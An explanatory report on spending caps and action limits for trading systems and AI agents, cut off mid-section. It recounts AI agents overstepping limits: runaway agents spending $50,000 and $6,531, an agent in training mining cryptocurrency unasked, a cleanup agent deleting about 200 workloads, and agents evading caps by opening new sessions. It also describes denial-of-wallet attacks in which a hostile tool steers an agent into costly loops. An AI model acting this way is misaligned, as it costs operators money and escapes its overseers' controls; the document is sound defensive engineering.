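The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, and the warnings stopped none of it. One incident can't show how often warnings work, because a trader who heeds a warning rarely ends up in a regulator's report. The warning window was also badly designed, but alerts to other staff failed that morning too. A desk covering for absent colleagues did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders, and a second monitoring team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. People also learn to dismiss frequent warnings. After an earlier incident in 2020, a trader told the bank that the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

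### When a hard limit does harm

Traders often hold one position to offset the risk of another, so blocking a trade can increase risk. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of shares from a client and plans to sell $50 million of similar shares as a hedge. If only $10 million of its limit is left, a hard cap blocks most of the hedge and leaves the bank exposed to a fall in the price of $40 million of shares. A cap that counted every order as new exposure would also have blocked the trades Knight needed to exit billions of dollars in unwanted positions. A cap can allow orders that only reduce a position, but then the system needs an accurate record of positions, and PMON's reports that morning were inaccurate.

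Citigroup had a smaller loss of this kind in May 2018. A client was moving about 3.5 million shares of one company from another bank, which required Citigroup to enter matching orders to buy and sell them at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and entered an order for 2 million shares before the closing auction ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. In November 2020, a software update subjected Citigroup's own trades to a price limit meant for clients' orders. This delayed the hedge for a $12.5 million basket and caused a minor loss.

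These losses are small compared with $48 million or $460 million, although a blocked hedge could cost far more in a falling market. After the 2018 loss, Citigroup changed its software to check each exchange's maximum order size and stay within it, so the limit didn't need to be removed.

### Who may override a limit

The SEC's staff allow a broker to keep a hard block and still raise the limit after it triggers, if the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reason. A customer can't raise its own limit, since it would then be policing itself. The SEC also suggests warnings when a limit is near, so that the broker has time to act before a block leaves a hedge unfinished.

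Regulators still watch how firms use this freedom. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, gives the rule its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Firms should document any changes they make to limits during the day, according to the consultancy ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of trading firms. The law firm Linklaters' summary, *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, reports that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a control.

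Citigroup had several arrangements for overriding or changing its trading controls. Traders could override soft blocks themselves, and internal auditors found in 2020 that managers on some share-trading desks did not monitor these overrides. A separate desk had the authority to release orders that the trading software had suspended. In another system, traders changed a cap on trade size about 985 times over 14 months without the required approval, unaware that they needed it. Only 31 of these changes raised the cap.

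Temporary changes can also become permanent. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the $444 billion basket, this control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%. An expiry date on the increase would have returned the threshold to 5% automatically.

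## AI agents that overspend on computing and paid services

A broker can work out the most an order will cost before sending it, but this is harder for a call to a paid AI model, because the provider charges by the token and nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. Many spending controls therefore check the limit only once the actual cost is known, which is too late to stop the call that exceeds it.

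### Two runaway agents in 2026

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security business, Mandiant, describes an agent that a global financial services company used to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent came across a corrupted null value, the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. This cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details of the case.

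The calls cost about $3.30 each on average, and the agent made at least 250 a minute. At that pace, a hard cap of $500 would have stopped it in under 40 seconds.

The other agent was assigned to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. In May 2026, it rented five large AWS machines, each with 48 virtual processors, for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. The operator asked the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

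An agent can rent five machines with a handful of calls, so a cap on the number of calls would probably not prevent the overspending. A better cap would limit the total hourly price of everything the agent has running. Rented machines also keep costing money after the agent stops, so the operator has to shut them down as well as block new requests.

Both agents overspent while trying to do their assigned jobs. Researchers affiliated with Alibaba have also reported that an agent in training used their computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked.

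### A catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of overspending from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Khan chose 21 popular open-source projects for building or running agents that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about excessive cost. Khan then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such controls and 5 borderline cases.

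Most of the sums are small. The worst case cost one user about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. In 22 entries the software tracked costs badly or not at all, and in 13 the agent sent more and more text with each call. One tool for observing agents used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Another 13 entries involve growing storage. In 12 the overall budget was missing or unreliable, and in 11 an agent handed work to several sub-agents. In the remaining 12, the software ignored cost settings or handled images and other media expensively.

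A second person classified the reports independently. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for the type of report, such as an unfixed fault or a feature request, but only 0.44 for the cause of the overspending, so the counts for each cause are rough. The figure of 63 is also less certain than the 0.837 suggests, because it comes from a separate grouping by Khan. In the labels that the two people compared, 82 of the 110 entries were classified as faults.

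The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of them, and nobody knows how many people used the same software without trouble. As a check, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost problems and found likely cases in 12. This suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't give a rate per user. Khan found no case in which a control stopped an overrun before anyone had paid, but users have little reason to file a fault report when a cap works.

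### Reserving money before a call

A system can keep an agent's spending under a cap by setting money aside before each call. If the agent has spent $0.70 of a $1.00 budget, the system can set aside at most $0.30 for the next call.

1. The system estimates the most the next call could cost. It multiplies the length of the input, and the maximum length of the answer, by the provider's prices. Here the estimate is $0.20.
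2. It checks that the money already spent, the money reserved for other calls and the new estimate together come to no more than $1.00. In the same step, it reserves the $0.20, which leaves $0.10 free.
3. It sends the call and tells the provider the maximum length of the answer.
4. When the answer arrives, the system reads the actual cost from the provider's usage report, say $0.05, and charges it to the budget.
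5. It refunds the other $0.15, so the agent now has $0.25 free.

If the next call could cost $0.30, the system refuses it before sending anything. At every moment,

cap = money spent + money reserved + money free

and as long as no call costs more than its reservation, spending cannot exceed the cap. A lost connection needs care, because the provider may still charge for a call whose answer never arrived. The safe course is to keep the reservation until the system knows the actual cost.

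A system that checks spending only after each call can let an agent exceed its budget. If the agent has spent $0.95 of a $1.00 budget, the system allows another call because some money is left. If that call costs $0.20, the agent has spent $1.15, and the system blocks only the call after that.

Khan compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of $0.02. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs with each of five common controls, but never with Khan's reservation system. Two of the five controls checked the cost after each call. The other three limited the number of steps rather than spending, and in a related test such limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. Khan's system is written in Rust, but a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates did equally well with a single agent.

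### How parallel sub-agents pass the same check

Agents often split a job among sub-agents that work at the same time. These sub-agents can overspend in the same way as the two agents in Peng and Wu's example, which both passed the same balance check, and the excess grows with the number of agents. If $10 is left and 50 sub-agents each try to make a $9 call, all 50 calls can pass the check and cost $450 in total.

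Khan reproduced this error with three sub-agents. Each call cost 0.023 cents, and the system estimated it at 0.031 cents. One version had no lock. It checked a shared balance before each call and recorded the spending afterwards. A second version used a lock so that only one sub-agent at a time could check the balance and reserve money. A third version gave each sub-agent its own third of the budget.

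| Version | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, unlocked | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, locked, with reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, with the lock written in Rust, also stayed under the cap in all 30 runs. Khan had turned off most of the randomness in the model's answers, so the runs were nearly identical. They show how the error works but not how often it happens in practice.

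The safe versions also refused calls that the budget could have covered. Two calls would have cost 46, under the cap of 60, but the locked version had to reserve 31 for each, or 62 in total, so it ran only one. If the second sub-agent had waited for the first call to finish, its reservation would have fitted, because 23 + 31 is 54. A system that queues calls instead of refusing them would therefore wrongly block fewer calls. With separate shares of 20 each, no sub-agent could reserve 31, so none ran. Brokers who divide a customer's limit among several exchanges face the same problem.

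A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. In Khan's Rust design, a program does not compile if it copies a budget or spends from one it has already handed over. This protects against careless programming, but code outside the system can still spend money without going through it.

### The price of caution

A reservation has to cover the most expensive answer the model might give, and most answers cost far less. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. The average is 6.2 times, but the median is about 2.5, so a minority of very cautious estimates raises the average. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50, it spends $500 but may have to reserve $3,000. This excess matters most for customers who pay in advance.

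High estimates also leave money unused near the limit. In a trial with a $0.05 cap, Khan's system completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, with $0.0096 unspent. The tasks had cost about $0.0018 each, so the remaining money would have paid for about five more. But the system reserved 5.6 times the actual cost on average, or about $0.0104 per task, which was slightly more than it had left.

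Better estimates reduce this waste. Adjusting the estimates to past calls lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the input tokens more exactly brings it close to the actual cost but delays each call by one to two seconds.

Reasoning models are harder to budget for because they write out intermediate steps that the customer pays for but may never see. Khan estimates that these steps are 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and warns that the ordinary limit on answer length may not cover them. If it doesn't, a call can cost more than the amount reserved for it, and total spending can exceed the cap. Khan recommends using providers' separate limits on reasoning as the main control, with reservations as a backup.

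The count also depends on accurate usage reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of each call's true cost. Of 1,000 sessions, 666 exceeded the cap, and the average excess across all 1,000 was 14%. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Checking the provider's actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%.

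### Attackers who run up the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes a victim's system spend money, without necessarily stealing anything. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who control an outside tool the agent already uses, such as a document search. The attacker needs no password or access to the victim's computers. The tool returns long, plausible results and suggests another search.

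Agents usually send the whole conversation to the model with every call, so the victim pays for each result again and again. If the initial prompt has P tokens and each result adds T, then N calls process

N × P + T × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens in total. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and twenty process 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the cost.

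In the tests with listed prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40 and 51 of 69 attacks cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. These amounts are small, but an attacker can repeat the attack across many sessions. In the study, total input also grew to as much as 14,293 times that of the first call. That ratio sounds more alarming than the dollar figures because the attack sessions began with a message of only two to ten tokens.

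An agent can reduce the cost by keeping short summaries of old results instead of the full text. On tasks that needed earlier results, Zhang and colleagues found that agents with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. When the system deleted the old results instead, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider.

The researchers also proposed four caps, on the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of tool calls and the money spent. Together these stopped all 41 recorded attacks in the tests, although recorded attackers can't change their tactics in response. The cap on tool calls at first allowed only five rounds of tool use in a row, so it interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps. After the researchers made that cap depend on how fast the prompt was growing, it interrupted none of them.

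The study tested the spending cap separately on 24 legitimate tasks. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent completed 13. It completed 22 when the cap started at $0.10 and the system raised it to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones that the system could verify. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113. The study did not test a fixed cap of $0.16, so some or all of the improvement may come from the extra money. Requiring milestones does, however, prevent an agent stuck in an attacker's loop from getting the increase.

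### One budget per subtask, with a reserve for recovery

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also link spending to verified progress. Their system divides a job into subtasks in advance and gives each a single token budget, based on what similar work needed in ordinary runs. The agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its plan. It can start the next subtask only after finishing the current one, which the system checks in the business's records instead of trusting the agent's report.

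The system reserves budget for each model call and withholds the result until it has recorded the cost and checked for side effects. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck, the system may try to rescue it with tokens from a separate pool. All subtasks share this pool, and it is never refilled, so an attacker can't collect a new budget by causing one failure after another.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service work, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash. Without attacks, agents completed 76% of tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task, with or without the defence. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack. Its third column compares total use with and without the defence, and the fourth shows how much of the attack's added use the defence prevented.

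| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Reduction in total tokens | Share of the increase prevented | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | 76.9% | About 96% | −3 points |
| Misleading text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 22.5% | About 65% | −14 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | About 29% | +5 points |

False errors added fewer than 40,000 tokens per task, so there was less to save. The 14-point fall, from 57% to 43%, is a real drawback of the tighter limits. Across all attack strengths, the system completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it.

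The comparison agent had no token budget, so the study can't show how much better this elaborate system is than a plain cap with reservations. The system also needs work that someone can divide up in advance and check against a database. Refunds and bookings suit this well, but open-ended research or programming is harder to divide and check.

### Which provider limits actually stop spending

Providers can enforce a limit on their own servers, so a mistake in the customer's program cannot bypass it. But some provider controls only send a warning, and others act on billing data that arrives late.

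| Control | At the limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Budgets | Sends an alert or, if the customer sets this up, withdraws access after a delay | An account |
| AWS spend limit, announced in September 2026 | Pauses the project for the rest of the month | A project |
| Google Cloud budget alerts | Sends an alert | An account or part of one |
| Google Cloud Spend Caps, launched in July 2026 | Applies a monthly cap | Chosen services within a project |
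| OpenAI spending limits | Enforces a cap, according to Khan | An organisation |
| Anthropic spend limits | Refuses further requests | An organisation or workspace |

The programmer Simon Willison describes the new AWS and Google features in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026). When he wrote in October, AWS was still offering its spend limit to only some customers.

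Delay matters because

overspending ≈ spending per hour × hours before the control acts

At the accounting agent's pace, a ten-minute delay would cost more than $8,000. AWS's billing data can be about a day late, according to *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers, 2026), an article on the software news site InfoQ. In one case, attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency and ran up $14,000 in AI model charges in a day. A control that relied on billing data could have missed all of it. AWS logs actions within minutes, so an operator can watch the logs for new machines or model calls instead.

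A spending cap can also fail. Morales reported for Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap was billed $18,000 after an attacker found a forgotten public key and sent 60,000 requests. Customers should therefore test a cap with a small amount before they rely on it.

Khan points out that provider caps also can't limit individual agents within a session or add up spending across companies, and recommends using them as the outer limit, with reservations for each agent within it.

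### Should hard caps be the default?

Willison argues that services billed by use should have a hard spending cap on by default. An email warning doesn't help someone who is asleep while an agent spends thousands of dollars. Customers who want unlimited spending could tick a box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

A hard cap can take a working service offline. Willison expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. This is probably true of hobby projects and small companies, but an online shop that earns $2,000 an hour would lose $12,000 in a six-hour outage. Monthly caps can make outages longer. If a faulty agent uses up the allowance on the second day and the project is paused for the rest of the month, it stays offline for about four weeks unless someone raises the limit. An attacker could also exhaust the budget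 to shut the service down.

The objection is much weaker when the agent has its own budget, separate from that of the service customers use. The cap can then stop a runaway agent without taking the shop offline. An agent without a cap can also disrupt services, as the accounting agent disrupted live transactions while spending the $50,000. A budget measured in expected loss could count that disruption as well as the bill.

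Willison argues more convincingly for having a default cap than for any particular amount. British bank customers rarely choose their own contactless payment limit, and if cloud customers are similar, few will switch on a cap that is off by default. An experienced company that needs its service to stay up can remove a default cap in a minute, but a beginner may not learn that a cap is available until the bill arrives.

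## Amazon's rules over an agent's session history

A limit on an agent's cloud bill doesn't limit the money the agent gives away. A customer service agent can issue a $500 refund with a model call that costs a few cents, so it could refund $50,000 in a hundred calls that cost a few dollars altogether. To cap total refunds, a system has to add them up. In August 2026, AWS added rules that can do this, called temporal policies, to Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents.

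### How the gateway decides

AgentCore already had rules written in Cedar, a language that evaluates each request without regard to earlier events, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. To cover running totals, AWS wrote Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events.

The agent sends its tool calls through a gateway that runs outside its own code. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes what happens to each call:

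1. The agent asks the gateway for an action, such as a $500 refund. The request carries an identifier for the current session.
2. The gateway looks up the relevant earlier events in that session.
3. It checks the request against the rules, allows or denies it, and logs the decision.
4. If it allows the request, it passes the call to the tool and adds the result to the session's history.

The agent can't see the rules or edit the history, so an attacker who takes over the agent with a planted instruction still faces the same limits. The limits apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. If the agent also has a password for the payment system, it can issue refunds that the gateway never records.

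A permit rule allows an action and a forbid rule blocks it. The gateway denies anything that no rule permits, and one forbid rule overrides every permit. Either kind of rule can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can require that a supervisor approved this charge within the last 30 minutes. Caps use the operators count, which gives the number of matching events in a window, and sum, which adds up an amount from each of those events.

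### A $10,000 limit on refunds

Suppose a shop wants to cap its agent's refunds at $10,000 per session in any 24 hours. It needs one rule that permits refunds and another that forbids a refund if the session's refund requests over the past 24 hours, including this one, add up to more than $10,000.

| Time | Refund requested | Total over the past 24 hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $4,000 | $4,000 | Allowed |
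| 11:00 | $5,000 | $9,000 | Allowed |
| 14:00 | $2,000 | $11,000 | Denied |

According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule that counts requests includes those that the gateway denied and those that failed. With the denied refund included, a $500 refund at 15:00 would bring the total to $11,500, and the gateway would deny it too, even though the shop has paid out only $9,000. A mistyped refund of $50,000 would block every refund in that session for a day. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* avoids such false blocks by not counting denied calls.

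The reference documentation is less clear about whether denied requests count. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as "recorded for each authorized request", which could mean that they don't. A shop should test this before relying on either reading.

### What else shifts the threshold

A count includes the request that the gateway is deciding on. A rule that permits refunds while the count is "fewer than five" therefore allows only four, because the fifth request brings the count to five. Sums also include the current request. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers once their sum reaches $3,000, so if each transfer is $1,000, the gateway allows two and denies the third.

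The other complication is that the gateway records an action's response only when the action completes. A shop might prefer to add up responses, so that failed refunds don't count toward the cap. But that total leaves out actions that are still running, and agents often make several calls at once. InfoQ relays an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time under a $5,000 cap. Because none has completed, a rule that adds up responses allows all three, for a total of $6,000, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

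The excess grows with the number of simultaneous calls, as it does when sub-agents all pass the same balance check. AWS lets the gateway decide requests one at a time within a session, but this doesn't help a rule based on responses, because the gateway can decide the second request before the first refund returns a response.

A rule that adds up requests in effect reserves part of the budget for each refund, but a failed refund keeps its share until it drops out of the window, which causes some false blocks. A rule based on responses misses harm when calls overlap. AWS considers requests the safer choice for caps.

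A rule can also count the wrong event. In AWS's example of a $60,000 cap on trading, an agent makes trades of $15,000 and $22,000, and the gateway should deny a third trade of $30,000 because it would bring the total to $67,000. But the rule printed with the example adds up a cost field on price lookups, not on trades, so it would not enforce that cap. AWS offers a tool that translates written policies into Dogwood and checks that the result is valid, but AWS warns that a valid rule may not match what its author meant.

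AWS's tools can analyse a set of Cedar rules mathematically, but they can't analyse Dogwood's conditions on past events. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes Greenlight, an AWS service previewed on 1 December 2026 that uses mathematical proof to keep agents within written rules. Such a proof would not help a shop whose rule adds up the wrong amounts.

### Windows and sessions

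A window in these rules can last at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. An agent that refunds $9,999 a day stays within the shop's cap but pays out $299,970 in 30 days. It can do this in a single session, because a session ends only after 24 hours without activity. A shop that wants a monthly limit has to keep the running total somewhere else.

Each history also covers only one session, and whoever calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, so a new identifier starts an empty history. Ten sessions therefore allow $100,000 in refunds on the same day, and $3 million over 30 days. AWS warns that a session limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller".

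If the agent can choose the session identifier, it can get a new allowance whenever the gateway refuses a refund. This can happen without bad intentions, for example if a program responds to errors by starting a new session and trying again. The application that starts the agent should therefore set the identifier, and the agent should have no way to change it or to call the gateway under another one. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, when the agent runs on AWS's own service, AWS puts the session identifier and the user's identity into a signed token that the agent can't alter. If a company's own code calls the gateway directly, that code has to manage the identifier.

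Customers can open sessions too. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, which suits most uses but gives a fraudster who opens ten chats ten refund allowances. For limits that must hold across conversations, AWS suggests one fixed identifier per user. All of a user's conversations, even unrelated ones, then share one allowance. The gateway still keeps a separate history for each authenticated user, so fifty users could together receive $500,000 a day. Limiting the total requires a counter shared by all their sessions.

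Even the operator can reset the cap by accident. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions governed by that set of rules, because their histories may no longer match it. A customer who received $10,000 in the morning can receive another $10,000 in a new session that afternoon, even if the policy change had nothing to do with refunds.

The gateway has separate rate limits that apply to each user across all tools. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, they count requests, tokens and the time connections stay open, in windows of a second or a minute. The limits still apply when a user opens a new session, but they don't track the total dollars refunded. AWS has also previewed dollar limits for each user, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), but those cover spending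 on models.

Sometimes a rule tied to the thing at risk is better than one tied to the session. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who co-wrote Dogwood's announcement, gives the example of allowing one refund per order, up to the purchase price. Total refunds then can't exceed total sales, however many sessions the agent opens. The shop must enforce this using its own order records, because a second refund for the same order could come from a different session. An agent could still wrongly refund every order once, so the shop may want a daily cap as well.

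### Measuring false blocks before enforcement

An operator can first run a rule in log-only mode, in which the gateway evaluates the rule on real requests and records what it would have done, without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a counter for requests whose outcome would have changed if the rule had been in force. Suppose the gateway handles 40,000 refund requests in two weeks and the $10,000 cap would have blocked 60 of them. If staff review those 60 and find that 57 were legitimate, the cap would wrongly block about 0.14% of requests.

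The gateway evaluates each log-only rule separately, so a shop can test caps of $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000 on the same traffic and compare their false-block rates. These rates are inputs to the cost formula for card payments.

A log-only trial is less useful for detecting missed harm. If the counter stays at zero, the rule wouldn't have blocked anything so far, but that could be because there was no attack or because an attack stayed below the cap. The trial also can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. The agent might ask a supervisor for help, or split the refund and try again.

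### Limits on how many agents can start

GitHub takes a different approach to agents that run automatically in a code repository, for example when someone reports a fault. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes limits on how often these agents run and how many others they can start. By default, a workflow can assign work to only one further agent, so each generation has a single agent. If each agent could start three more, the tenth generation would contain 59,049. GitHub also enforces a ten-second delay between assignments that users can't switch off, and stops an agent after 20 minutes unless the repository's owner changes the setting.

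A repository can also limit how often each person triggers a workflow. With a limit of five runs an hour, one person can trigger up to 120 runs a day, and starting a new session doesn't reset the count. By default, GitHub exempts everyone with permission to change the code. This avoids false blocks for the people who use the workflows most, but it leaves their accounts uncapped if stolen. Owners can remove the exemption.

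GitHub's limits control how many agents are running, while AWS's session rules control what each one does. A company could use both, because a refund cap of $10,000 per session does little to limit total refunds if a faulty agent can start thousands of sessions.

### Allowances that refill

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) proposes setting each allowance by how easily someone can undo the action. Malhotra works at Anthropic on the systems that test and merge code, where a cleanup agent once deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds. The agent was trying to remove only unused workloads, but a fault emptied its filter, so the command matched everything. The deletions affected about 20 engineers, and some of the workloads were long training runs that may not have had a saved copy.

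The agent used an engineer's credentials, so it had permission for every deletion. Taking that permission away would have forced a person to approve routine cleanup. Malhotra instead recommends an allowance that refills over time and is larger for an agent's own work than for shared resources. Before setting it, the operator asks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how much damage a mistake would do. If the agent can't undo the action, or the damage would be unacceptable, someone else has to approve the action.

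Malhotra also considers how visible a mistake would be. Malhotra's team lets the agent switch a software test back on but leaves switching one off to a person, although both are equally easy to reverse. If the agent wrongly switches a test back on, the test fails and someone notices, but if it wrongly switches one off, everything appears to work while a fault reaches customers.

Enforcing these allowances requires knowing which agent is acting. An agent that chooses its own name can use up one allowance and continue under a new name, just as a caller of AWS's gateway can continue under a new session. Malhotra's solution is a separate program that labels each request with the agent's identity. Any jobs the agent starts inherit the label.

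After the accident, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour for each type of resource in each namespace, a separate area of the computing cluster. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of deletions. That depends on where the workloads were. If they had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of 10 per namespace would have prevented none of the deletions. A rate limit also keeps permitting irreversible actions as its allowance refills. With a cap of 20 deletions an hour in total, the faulty agent could still have deleted 200 workloads in ten hours, but the engineers would have had those hours to notice instead of 90 seconds.

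## One shared loss budget for a fleet of purchasing agents

Malhotra's allowances depend on how easily someone can undo an action, but they still count actions, so a $500 order would use as much of an allowance as a $50,000 one. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a budget that counts likely losses instead. Their example is a company with fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the company is willing to put up to $250,000 at risk over a trading day.

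On an ordinary day, the agents buy at different times and stay within that amount. But when a supplier's prices jump, the same alert gives all fifty agents a good reason to buy immediately. If each places a $50,000 order, the company has committed $2.5 million, although no agent has exceeded its own limits.

### Charging for the loss that would remain

A company rarely loses the full price of a mistaken order, because it can often cancel the order or get a refund. Each order therefore counts against the budget only for the loss likely to remain after any cancellation or refund. Because this loss varies, the amount counted is its 95th percentile, which the losses on 95 out of 100 similar orders would stay below.

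In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's price on average, which leaves an average loss of 25%. The 95th percentile of the loss is 52%, so

charge = 0.52 × price of the order

A $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget, so the $250,000 budget covers 32 such orders. On average, those orders would lose 32 × $3,750 = $120,000, or 48% of what the company tolerates. The average loss is far below the budget because the budget adds up 32 pessimistic estimates, and independent orders are very unlikely to all go badly. If the losses are independent, the total stays below about $140,000 in 95% of cases.

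The spending limits that companies can already put on agents' payment cards instead count the price paid, so a refundable hotel booking uses as much of the limit as a non-refundable one. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes limits per purchase or per period, on one card or across all of a cardholder's cards. A cap of $250,000 on prices would allow only 16 orders of $15,000. In tests with a mixture of refundable and final orders, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that counting remaining loss let through 1.8 times as much value as capping prices. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of order became more alike.

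A company could build a loss budget on top of such cards. Stripe can ask the company's own software to approve each purchase, and the software could check the loss budget before answering. If it doesn't answer in time (two seconds by default), Stripe applies the card's ordinary rules, including its limits on price.

### Reserving the charge at three levels

The design uses reservations, as in the budgets for token spending, but it checks three budgets for every order:

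1. An agent proposes an order. A trusted program outside the agent identifies the type of action from the tool and the service it calls, then looks up the charge. The agent can't supply either. If the program can't identify the action, it charges the rate for the most expensive type that might match.
2. The program checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow (a group of agents working on one job) and the whole company. In each, the charges already reserved or spent plus the new charge must stay within the budget.
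3. If any of the three budgets lacks room, the program denies the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three in a single step.
4. When the order goes through, the program records the reserved charge as spent. If someone cancels the order, the charge returns to all three budgets.

Suppose the agent's loss budget is $12,500, the workflow's is $150,000 and the company's is $250,000, and a $15,000 order counts as $7,800 against each. The agent's first order passes if the workflow and company budgets each have $7,800 free. A second $15,000 order would bring the agent's total to $15,600, which exceeds its budget, so the program denies it even if the company's budget has plenty left.

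*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already used the name "irreversibility budget" in a proposal for military agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1, and when an agent's scores add up to a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In the paper's scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5 and a shared budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the shared one can run out first. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think adding up scores suits a few closely supervised agents, but not large fleets whose losses can rise together.

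### One price alert in simulation

The simulation covers 1,000 time steps. In each step, an agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order, which rises to 5% for the 50 steps after the price alert. Fifty agents therefore propose about 24 orders outside those 50 steps and 125 during them. The median order price is about $15,000. The researchers ran each setting 300 times.

| Control | Average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance |
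|---|---|
| Individual limits, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Individual limits, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Individual limits, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker that sees losses 50 steps late | 2.2 |
| Shared loss budget, any fleet size tested | About 0.48 |

With fifty agents, the individual limits allowed every order, and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. With ten agents, it stayed within the tolerance. The loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. The number of orders explains the size of the overshoot, since about 149 orders that each lose $3,750 come to $559,000, or 2.2 times the tolerance, and some orders are much larger than the median.

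The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in all 300 runs. This result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.3%.

The circuit breaker stopped the whole fleet once observed losses reached $250,000. Even with no reporting delay, it acted slightly too late because it counted losses only after the orders were final. With a delay of 50 steps, which is as long as the burst itself, it missed most of the burst. If the 1,000 steps represent an eight-hour day, that delay is 24 minutes.

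Dividing the budget equally among the agents would also keep the company within its tolerance, but each agent's $5,000 share would not cover the charge for a single $15,000 order.

### Splitting a transfer among agents

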